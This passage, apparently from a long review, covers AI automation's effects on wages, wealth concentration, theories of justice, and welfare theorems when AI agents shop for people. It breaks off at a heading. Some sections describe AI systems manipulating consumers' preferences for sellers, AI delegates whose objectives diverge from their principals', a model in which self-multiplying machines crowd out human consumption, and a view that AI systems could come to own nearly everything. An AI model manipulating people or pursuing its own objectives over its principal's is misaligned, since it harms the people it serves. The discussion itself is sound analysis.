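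The wage results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme case ends up 9.2% below the path without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage ends up 30.1% above that path.

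Workers do worst when AI is widespread but saves little on each task, because they lose their pay for the task while the economy gains only the small saving. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) likewise argues that automation could help workers only if AI vastly outperforms them. In one variant that Korinek and colleagues tried, capital is scarce and no new human tasks appear. GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of that gain.

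Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median expectations imply results close to the substantial scenario. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could undo the large wage gains outside cognitive work. It also omits the fall in spending that layoffs can cause, and it assumes people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in the new one. Its unemployment and wage figures may therefore be too optimistic for any given amount of automation.

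### Labour's share and the investment boom

Workers' share of US business income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This is the usual measure, which divides labour compensation by the value that non-farm businesses add (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). A wider measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which this wider share is below half.

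Most of the decline in labour's share of US income came before generative AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). One possible cause goes back further. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but made up for only about half of it between 1987 and 2017. The size of the fall is disputed. Imas cites work by Atkinson in which labour's share has not fallen once the accounting rules are held constant.

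If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Korinek and colleagues assume output per worker would grow by about 1.7% a year without AI.

AI could also lower labour's share without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory or office building that costs the same, so this shift reduces demand for labour. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, rather than mass unemployment.

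The argument relies on capital being scarce, since otherwise investors could pay for both the data centre and the factory. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found some support for it. Data centres are drawing construction workers and equipment away from other projects, because builders' gross margins on data centres are more than twice as high. But the effect on other companies' borrowing costs has been limited so far. Crowding out may therefore ease once the construction industry has expanded, unless AI investment grows just as fast.

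### Young workers and exposed jobs

The clearest sign of AI in the employment data is a fall in the hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, and base pay has not adjusted.

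Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the 19% gap as the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Using one such survey, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. Both findings could be true, since a graduate who fails to get a programming job and waits tables instead counts as employed.

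Evidence from Europe is also mixed. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In Denmark, the research that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed in 2025 put AI's effects below 1%. A Yale Budget Lab analysis of October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

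The effects are larger in online freelancing, where clients can switch to AI for their next job. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for AI-related work rose.

One would expect AI to have only small effects on total employment at its present level of use. Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms use it for only some tasks and some of the time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of all work, and that firms used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work.

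At that level, employment data offer little evidence about full automation. The three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026 and differ little until after 2027, so today's figures are consistent with any of them. Even several more years of data would come from an economy in which machines still need people, and would not show what happens to wages once they don't. More useful evidence would come from services where a machine is already as good as a person and buyers can choose either. Measuring how much extra buyers pay for a person, and whether that premium grows as buyers become richer, would test Imas's argument directly.

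## Who comes to own the capital, and whether that would be fair

If labour's share of income becomes small and stays that way, a household's income will depend mostly on what it owns. People have always owned very unequal amounts, but in the past the economy's need for workers limited how far that inequality could compound.

### Why fortunes used to hold themselves back

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more than other people and earn better returns, so wealth keeps concentrating unless something like a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because when rich families bought more machines, there were too few people to run them, so returns fell and wages rose. They compare the families to owners of oases in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so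 cheap that their combined income falls.

In the earlier example of a tenfold rise in capital, the owners' combined income falls by 80% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but rises 5.4-fold if it is 2 and tenfold if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Full automation pushes the economy towards perfect substitution, where saving by the rich no longer lowers their returns or raises anyone's pay.

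### How unequal ownership is now

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%.

Rich and poor households hold very different mixes of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Company shares stand to gain much more, and few people own many of them. The wealthiest 1% hold 54% of the public shares that American households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the bottom half hold 1%. Assuming everyone within each group holds the same amount, the Gini coefficient is 0.9, so the true figure must be higher. *Redistributive Policies for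 the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that ownership of AI services will be even more concentrated, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market.

Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini of "say, 0.95", an illustrative figure they did not calculate. A Gini of 0.95 would result if 5% of people shared all income equally and the other 95% had none. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would settle at such a level only if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. If the rich keep saving a larger fraction or earning a higher return, inequality keeps rising.

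### How a gap compounds

Suppose capital returns 20% a year and nobody earns a wage. Each owner below starts with $1 million.

| Owner | Growth of wealth per year | Wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Family that saves 90% of its income | 18% | $143 million |
| Foundation that spends 5% of its assets each year | 15% | $66 million |
| Family that saves 50% of its income | 10% | $17 million |
| Family that saves 50% but earns only 15% | 7.5% | $9 million |
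| Family that spends all its income | 0% | $1 million |

After 30 years, the family that saves 90% is about eight times as rich as the one that saves half. It spends less at first, $20,000 a year compared with $100,000, but from the 23rd year it spends more. At today's kind of return, 5%, the same difference in saving would make it only 1.8 times as rich over the same period, and wages would obscure even that difference. A household that starts with no capital and has no wage never accumulates any, whatever the return.

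Over long periods, saving more matters more than starting out ahead. If frugal families saved 90% of their income and everyone else saved half, the frugal families could start with just 1% of all wealth and own more than half of it after 66 years. An equal start would not prevent wealth from becoming concentrated. If everyone began with the same amount and half of them saved at the higher rate, that half would own 89% of all wealth after 30 years.

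Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning the capital. Suppose an investment doubles or loses 60% each year, with equal odds. The average gain is 20% a year, but someone who stakes everything loses a fifth of their money over one good year and one bad one. Someone who stakes a third each time gains about 3% a year over the same two years. This is the stake given by the Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth. Trammell and Patel note that if people save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

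### Private markets

In practice, people do not have the same opportunities to invest. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. They expect the trend to continue, though AI might reverse it by making it easier to value such firms or cheaper to pool small savings.

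Most of the growth in the AI company Anthropic's value, for example, came before its stock-market listing in November 2026. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at around $1.1 trillion just after the listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). The gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between. One venture firm's $435 million stake grew to about $7 billion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Anthropic had considered setting aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*), but they would still have been buying after most of the growth. Anyone who bought when trading opened, at $111.50, had lost about a quarter of their money by the next afternoon.

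Ordinary shareholders got some of the earlier gain, because Amazon and Google own about $316 billion of Anthropic and most pension and index funds own Amazon and Google. A great deal also went to people who worked at Anthropic. The seven founders hold about $142 billion, and Cameron puts employees' options and other equity at close to $250 billion at the offer price. New fortunes like these displace old ones, but Trammell and Patel point out that this turnover ends once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody already owns.

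### Inheritance

Today, most people build up capital by saving from their wages when young, then live on it when old. Without wages, the young would have to wait for their parents' money. If people also lived much longer, they might spend most of their lives poor and their last two or three decades extremely rich.

Family fortunes have usually ended because some heir spent them. That heir's children could then work for a living, but in a fully automated economy such children would have no wages to rebuild from. Families would therefore have strong reasons to put their wealth in trusts that stop descendants from spending it. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, but they would still grow quickly if capital returned 20%.

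### How savings frictions divide capitalists from workers

All of this can happen even if households are equally patient. In work dated March 2026, the economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens trace the split between capitalists and workers to savings frictions, which are costs and barriers that give some households a lower return than others.

A simplified example, separate from their model, shows how the split can arise. Two households, a large investor and a small saver, each spend 5% of their wealth every year. The investor earns the full return on machines, while the saver earns two percentage points less because of fees and lack of access.

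- If machines return 5%, the investor's wealth stays constant. The saver's shrinks by 2% a year and halves in about 35 years, leaving that household dependent on wages.
- If machines return 20%, both get richer, but the investor pulls ahead by a factor of nearly six in a century.

The result depends on the friction lasting. A cheap fund that gave small savers the same return as large ones would remove it.

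### When automation can pay for itself

Workers' savings have also helped the people who build machines to pay for them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when the builders stop needing that help. Their model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply. A fixed share of each kind of income is saved. Breakaway occurs when the savings from physical capital and artificial labour are enough to maintain the existing machines and automate further tasks.

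The table gives an illustration in which owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10% of theirs.

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Income from physical capital | 35 | 34.3 |
| Income from artificial labour | 15 | 35 |
| Wages | 50 | 28.7 |
| Saving from the two non-wage incomes | 20 | 27.7 |
| Investment needed | 24 | 26 |

Edhan and Hellman prove that, in their model, automation that at first depends on workers' savings can later continue without them, even though output has fallen. This is possible because income has moved to people who save a larger share of it.

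Breakaway does not require full automation, and it can happen while wages are rising. Adding artificial labour lowers total wages only if it substitutes closely enough for human labour. When physical capital earns a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour must exceed 3. Near full automation, total wages can approach zero even as pay rises in the few remaining jobs. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start to reduce their reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to fall. This result assumes that outside finance costs investors more than their own funds.

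The model assigns saving rates to kinds of income but does not specify which people receive that income. If every worker held an equal stake in the machines, breakaway could happen without any concentration of wealth. Breakaway does change how workers come to own capital, because builders of machines no longer need workers' savings and so no longer have to offer a return on them.

### Poor countries

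Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and know-how and employ underused workers much more productively. When machines can run without workers, that advantage disappears. A country with a tenth of America's capital per person would stay at roughly a tenth of America's income per person, even if both economies grew quickly.

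Oil, minerals or sunlight would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) finds that a country may lose the capital it already has. The simulated country imports its AI and pays a licence fee worth about an eighth of output to owners abroad, who use some of it to buy local assets. Foreigners end up with about 70% of the capital stock, or almost all of it if the fee rises to a quarter of output or more. Wossnig has the United Kingdom and the European Union in mind, so even countries that start rich could lose their capital this way. These results come from one model with an assumed fee and are not forecasts.

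### What could slow the concentration

Some heirs will still squander their inheritance, but this changes who owns the capital more than how concentrated ownership is. Ray and Mookherjee, in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021), show that labour's share of income can fall to zero as long as robots can reproduce themselves, some households are very patient, and people's spending patterns eventually stop changing as they get richer. This holds even if most households are impatient, because the patient ones keep accumulating capital and end up owning it.

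Death limits the concentration of wealth more if it breaks up estates. In a version of Wossnig's model without redistribution, some households persistently earn higher returns than others, yet the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, with the top 1% holding 24% of wealth. It settles because newcomers with little wealth replace households that die, and because wage earners keep buying shares. Large inheritances would weaken the first effect, and full automation would weaken the second.

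Owners could give away a substantial amount. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth about $114 billion or a tenth of the company, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Money given to a foundation that spends slowly also stays concentrated, under a different owner.

Broad share ownership does more, since a household that owns some capital gains as the economy grows. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and as the arithmetic above shows, even equal holdings become unequal if people save at different rates. Keeping them equal would take repeated redistribution, which a later section covers.

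The 20% in the table is the return after machines lose value to obsolescence, so it might consist of 50% in rent minus 30% in depreciation. In the scenario Albrecht sets out in Economic Forces, accumulation stops once the rent has fallen to about 33%, leaving a return of 3%. At that return, the family that saves 90% would outgrow the one that saves half by a factor of only 1.4 in 30 years. Whether returns fall that far depends on technical progress, as the section on wages explained. Whatever the return, with 30% depreciation an heir who spent all the rent and replaced no machines would have only 3% of the fortune left after ten years.

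All of this assumes that people still own the machines and that courts still enforce their claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that neither assumption is safe once AI systems are far more capable than their owners. If AI systems could hold property, he expects them to earn the best returns and eventually own nearly everything. This is a serious objection to the claim that today's rich will own the future, but it gives no reason to expect that ordinary households will own more of it.

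Wealth would therefore become as concentrated as Trammell and Patel describe only if returns stay high and fortunes pass down largely intact. If both conditions hold, the ordinary checks on concentration look too weak to prevent it.

### Entitlement and the history of a fortune

Theories of justice disagree sharply about the people who build or buy the first machines. They disagree much less about their great-grandchildren.

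The entitlement theory in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the most favourable to inherited wealth. It judges a holding by how it came about. People are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature or received voluntarily from someone entitled to it. In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. If the fans had a right to their money, Nozick thinks Chamberlain now has a right to it. By the same reasoning, if a chip investor was entitled to a fortune and it passed by bequest to heirs in the 22nd century, they would be entitled to it too, however unequal the distribution of wealth became. The heirs would not need to have done anything to earn it, because the theory requires only that each giver had the right to give it.

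Nozick does set a limit, adapted from John Locke. Nobody may take something out of common use if that leaves others worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person may not claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, but a researcher who makes a new drug from materials anyone could get may set any price, because without the researcher there would be no drug. Nozick also excludes losses from ordinary competition, so an AI system that puts a translator out of work does not violate this limit.

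An automated economy could still violate Nozick's condition that private ownership must not leave others worse off, because machines could compete with people for land and energy. Restrepo's argument that workers as a group cannot lose from AI fails in much the same circumstances, when machines and people compete for something scarce. Nozick believed that free markets would not in fact violate his condition, but that would be hard to maintain if robot factories and solar panels covered most of the land and people could not afford the rest.

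Past wrongs also affect whether ownership is fair. Nozick holds that unjust acquisitions must be rectified, so he could not simply approve of a fortune built on training data that a company had no right to use.

Nozick later had doubts about inheritance. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he proposed that people should be able to pass on what they had added to their wealth but not what they had inherited. How this would apply to machines depends on what counts as adding. If an heir's robots multiply a hundredfold without any work by the heir, it is not obvious that the heir has added anything.

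### Desert when the machine does the work

Many people defend market incomes by arguing that those who contribute more deserve more. The economist Gregory Mankiw, for example, argues in *Defending the One Percent* (2013) that people should receive what they contribute to others. The founders of an AI company have a reasonable claim of this kind, but how much they deserve is debatable, because much of their gain depended on timing and on other people's earlier discoveries.

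The claim that people deserve their income is weaker when the income comes from capital. A machine's marginal product shows what the machine adds, and crediting that to the owner takes a further argument. The usual argument is that the owner waited or took a risk. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), preferred "waiting" to the older word "abstinence" because the biggest savers often lived in luxury. An heir whose $1 billion earns 20% a year can spend $100 million of the $200 million return and still let the fortune grow by 10%. The heir's saving is useful, because investment would fall if every owner spent everything. But it is hard to see how such a comfortable sacrifice could deserve $200 million a year when a nurse's work deserves so much less.

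Once machines also choose the investments, owners of capital have almost nothing left to contribute. People then no longer deserve most of the income they receive, but it does not follow that everyone deserves an equal share. A theory based on what people deserve does not cover how to divide income that nobody earned, so the division has to follow some other principle.

### Rawls and the ownership of machines

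John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A common defence of high pay is that it encourages people to use their effort and talent in ways that benefit everyone. Trammell and Patel note that this defence no longer applies under full automation, because robots' output doesn't depend on how much their owners earn.

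Concentrated ownership can still be defended on the grounds of investment. Taking capital from those who save most slows growth, and the slowdown is permanent in an economy driven by capital. Suppose a concentrated economy grows at 15% a year and gives 5% of its income to the worst-off, while one with dispersed ownership starts with the same income, grows at 12% and gives them 20%. The worst-off do better under dispersed ownership for the first 52 years and worse after that. The difference principle alone does not settle which generation's poor should count. Rawls treated that question separately. He required each generation to save a fair amount for the next, but did not require the present poor to give up whatever would maximise growth.

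Rawls ranked the difference principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He thought people with similar talent and motivation should have a roughly equal chance to influence politics. Extreme concentration of capital would threaten that equal chance even if it made the poor richer.

John Rawls did not think generous benefits were enough to make a society just. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he rejected welfare-state capitalism because it lets a small class control most productive assets and then compensates everyone else. He thought a just society would be either a form of democratic socialism or a "property-owning democracy", which spreads both capital and skills widely from the start. Full automation leaves skills with little market value, so a property-owning democracy would have to rely on spreading ownership of the machines.

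Other parts of Rawls's theory fit an automated economy badly. He treats citizens as people who cooperate in producing what they share, and he wrote in 1988 that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. If nobody's work is needed, the expectation that people contribute work can no longer distinguish the surfers from anyone else, including people who live on inherited wealth.

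In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls refused to extend the difference principle across borders, partly because he thought a country's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and the industriousness of its people. If countries' relative incomes came to depend on how much capital each had when automation arrived, that reason would mostly no longer apply.

### Luck, choice and having enough

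Luck egalitarians, such as G. A. Cohen in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), hold that people should not be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. By this standard, inherited ownership of machines is among the clearest injustices. An heir is richer than a person born with nothing because of who their parents are, and neither person's later effort will close the gap.

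The theory is less clear about the first generation. Ronald Dworkin's *Equality of Resources* (1981) separates the results of deliberate gambles from luck that nobody chose. If two people had the same savings and only one bought shares in AI companies, the resulting difference in wealth may be fair. Most people never had that choice, because they had no savings or the companies were private. The patience to save may also depend partly on upbringing, which people don't choose.

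Luck egalitarianism can be harsh on people who did choose. Someone who spends an inheritance in their twenties is responsible for the result, but in an economy without wages they could never recover. Elizabeth Anderson makes this kind of harshness one of her main objections to the theory in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999).

Harry Frankfurt, in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), argued that it matters whether people have enough, and that inequality has no moral importance in itself. Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Dos Capital*. He would gladly live in a world where he was a thousand times richer and other people owned galaxies. In an economy that rich, a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable.

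Mowshowitz adds that people without capital would need that support to survive, and he accepts that great wealth tends to become power over others. Anderson's own account of equality starts from this concern about power. She thinks justice requires that people can relate to one another as equals, with nobody living at another's mercy. If a few owners could stop a household's high income at will, the household would have enough by Frankfurt's standard, but its dependence on those owners would still fail Anderson's.

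## What market prices still guarantee when AI agents do the choosing

In a market economy, prices direct machines towards making what people want, whoever owns the machines. The case for trusting prices to do this rests largely on the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in 1951. Under the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A market is in equilibrium when all buyers and sellers have done the best they can at the going prices and supply equals demand.

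The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- Everything that matters to people has a price, and buyers know what they are getting.
- People affect one another only through what they buy and sell, so there is no pollution, for example.
- There is always something that a person would like a little more of.
- Each person picks whatever suits them best out of what they can afford.

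For the proof, suppose a different allocation would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than she could spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, they could have bought it and spent the change on something else they wanted. The new allocation is therefore worth more in total than the old one. But firms have chosen the output that is worth most at those prices, so the economy cannot produce the new allocation.

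The proof does not depend on how much Ann had to spend, so the theorem does not favour any particular distribution. Under the second welfare theorem, a government can achieve any efficient allocation, however equal or unequal, by first redistributing what people own in the right way and then leaving the rest to a competitive market. This requires further assumptions, mainly that large-scale production has no cost advantage. That assumption is doubtful for AI companies, since training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap.

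Under the second welfare theorem, a government that wants a fairer outcome can change who owns what and leave the rest to the market, without controlling prices. This makes initial ownership the main question of fairness. The advice was hard to follow in an economy of wage earners, because most people's main asset was their ability to work, which no government can transfer from one person to another. Full automation would remove that obstacle, because governments can transfer shares in machines, although owners who expected further transfers might save less.

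### When an agent shops for its principal

The proof assumes that Ann buys the better bundle if she can afford it. If an AI agent shops for her, it may not buy that bundle because of the delegation gap. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two effects. At given prices, Ann ends up with the wrong goods, just as if she had made a mistake herself. If many agents make similar mistakes, prices also stop reflecting what people want. Firms then make too much of some things and too little of others, which affects even people who do their own shopping.

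Agents can also bring markets closer to the theorem's ideal because they can compare far more offers than a person would. According to Hadfield and Koh, the agents' mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer has little effect on the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose 10,000 agents each estimate what a product is worth to their principals, and their errors average zero with a spread (standard deviation) of $10. The typical error in the average estimate depends on how the agents' errors are related:

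| Relation between the agents' errors | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|
| Independent | $0.10 |
| Correlation of 0.01 between any two agents | $1.00 |
| Five equally popular models, each with one error shared by all its users | $4.47 |
| The same five models, but one has 80% of the users and the others 5% each | $8.06 |
| One model for everyone | $10.00 |

The first figure, $0.10, is $10 divided by the square root of 10,000. If every agent also overvalued the product by $1, that bias would remain $1 however many buyers there were.

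Even independent errors can distort demand. If 10,000 people each value a product at $95 and it costs $100, none of them should buy it. But if their agents' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10, about 31% of the agents would buy it. The errors average zero, but only those that push an estimate above $100 lead to a purchase. Prices therefore stay undistorted only if the errors cancel out in the quantities bought as well as in the estimates.

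Errors that cancel out across the market still hurt individual buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which "AI clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but each represents its person slightly inaccurately. When compatibility depends on enough characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by relying on the clones.

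### Many buyers, few models

AI models already share some shopping errors. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products in a mock online shop, without telling them the buyer's tastes. All three favoured the top row of the page, so switching between them would not remove that bias. But they preferred different columns, and those biases would partly cancel out if buyers used a mix of models. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some stapler brands never sold.

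*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026), a larger comparison, examined the preferences that nine models generate for flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models agreed little with one another, even on the most likely choices. The choice of model affected the preferences more than the wording of the prompt did. A market where many models are widely used would therefore have some protection against shared errors, but it would lose that protection if most people chose the same model.

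Human shoppers share errors too, since they see the same advertisements and follow the same fashions. But their habits usually change gradually, whereas a developer can change the behaviour of millions of agents in a day. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. This moved sales between products although no buyer's tastes had changed.

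### Perrier's version of the first theorem

The classical theorem divides the world into people, who make choices and whose welfare counts, and things, which do neither. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates it for an economy in which AI systems can have any of four statuses:

| Status | Role | Does its own welfare count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does what its technology and assigned use determine | No |
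| Delegate | Chooses for a principal, perhaps with a different objective | No |
| Agent | Makes its own economic decisions | Yes |
| Welfare subject | Matters morally in its own right, for example because it is sentient | Yes |

Perrier reserves "agent" for systems whose own welfare counts, so a shopping agent is a delegate in this scheme. A system's status can change which outcomes are efficient. Suppose giving an AI system idle time would benefit it and leave nobody else worse off. Refusing would be efficient if the system were a tool, but inefficient if it were a welfare subject. The theorem takes these statuses as given. A later section covers the legal question of whether such systems could also own property.

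For a delegate, Perrier defines the divergence:

D = U − W

Here U is the value the agent's objective gives to an option, and W is the principal's welfare from it, measured on the same scale. Perrier proves that the principal's loss can't exceed the divergence, U − W, on the chosen option minus the divergence on the best one. Suppose option A is worth $100 to Ann and option B is worth $90, but her agent values A at $92 and B at $97. The agent picks B, and Ann loses $10, which is within the limit of 7 − (−8), or $15. If the agent overvalued both options by $50, the divergences would be equal and the limit would be zero, so it would still choose A.

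Perrier also lets welfare depend on people's rights and on the institutions under which they choose. The theorem then requires that:

- Each AI system's status is settled before trade begins.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, belongs to someone by assignment, or has institutional protection. For example, a household might sell access to its data but have legal protection against covert persuasion.
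- Each delegate either shares its principal's objective or faces a cost that makes it choose as the principal would.
- Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or being subject to regulation.
- Traders can verify quality, origin, liability and whether a system pursues its stated objective, and prices reflect these things.

The usual assumptions about price-taking and people's wants also apply. The original proof then still works when rights are added to the goods people can have. The result reduces to the classical theorem if every AI system is a tool, rights are the same in every alternative, verification is complete, and only human welfare counts.

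The result is correct, but it relies heavily on its assumptions, most clearly the condition on delegates. A charge equal to the divergence would always satisfy this condition, because U − D is W. But to set that charge, someone would have to know exactly what the principal wants, and the delegation gap exists because the principal could not specify that. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of how developers train their systems, but does not show that these would produce the right charge.

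The theorem also compares only allocations under the same institutions, with protected and assigned rights held fixed, so an economy with badly chosen rights can still count as efficient. Perrier does not prove that an equilibrium meeting all the conditions exists, or that markets must be inefficient when a condition fails. The theorem is most useful as a list of conditions to check for possible problems.

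Some of these problems predate AI. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that economies with imperfect information or missing markets are generally inefficient, even compared with what a government with the same information could achieve. No real economy has ever met the conditions under which the first welfare theorem guarantees efficiency, so the main question is whether AI agents make the failures larger.

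### Missing markets

Perrier gives verification as an example of a missing market. Suppose half the products on sale are genuine and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are fakes worth $20. If AI-generated certificates make them impossible to tell apart, buyers will pay at most $60 for either. Sellers whose genuine products cost $70 to make then leave the market. Buyers would have paid $100 for those products, so each lost sale wastes $30. George Akerlof described this problem for used cars in 1970, but AI could spread it to many more goods by making false evidence easy to produce.

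In a more extreme model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, machines can produce either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, machines produce only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that prices can fail completely when buyers cannot check what a machine will do. Real buyers may be less helpless, since a factory owner would presumably notice if the machines stopped producing consumer goods.

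### When manipulation changes what people want

The welfare theorems take people's preferences as given. If a seller's AI system can change those preferences, it becomes unclear which ones the market should satisfy. Someone talked into buying a $500 watch may be happy with it, or may regret it a week later.

The errors that manipulation causes can even help consumers as a group. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies a monopolist whose customers see advertising that can raise each person's willingness to pay by a chosen amount. In the paper's main example, scaled up here to 1,000 people, willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the product costs nothing to make. Without manipulation, the monopolist charges $50, sells 500 units and earns $25,000.

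Now suppose an AI system persuades everyone who values the product at between $7 and $27 that it is worth exactly $27. The monopolist can then sell 930 units at $27 and earn slightly more than before, so it cuts the price by almost half. By their original valuations, 200 buyers overpay by a total of $2,000. But all the other buyers gain, and total consumer surplus rises from $12,500 to about $24,600, not counting the cost of the manipulation.

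Dai and Koh calculate that the price would rise to about $82 if the same technology served the seller. Advertising that increased everyone's valuation equally would raise the price to only about $57, so the manipulation is powerful because it is precisely targeted. The people the system manipulates into buying lose in both cases.

This is a weak argument for tolerating agents' errors. It depends on a monopolist having set the price too high. In a competitive market the price is already close to cost, so there is little to gain. A seller who controls the technology would also choose the $82 version. And Dai and Koh find that manipulation gives consumers no gains, judged by their original valuations, that selective information could not. A shopping agent could lower prices without misleading anyone about what a product is worth to them. For example, in a model by Shota Ichihashi and Alex Smolin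 that Hadfield and Koh cite, an AI system lowers a monopolist's price by biasing which products it recommends.

Manipulation also weakens the second theorem. Perrier (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that a transfer may not have its intended effect if someone changes people's preferences before they trade. For example, a government could give every household shares in AI companies, and a persuasive AI system could then talk many of them into selling cheaply. Perrier adds that money cannot make up for the loss of some rights, and that a planner has no fixed target when an AI system's preferences change with context. The standard proof fails in these cases, but they do not rule out reaching a fair outcome another way.

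### Do current models have stable preferences?

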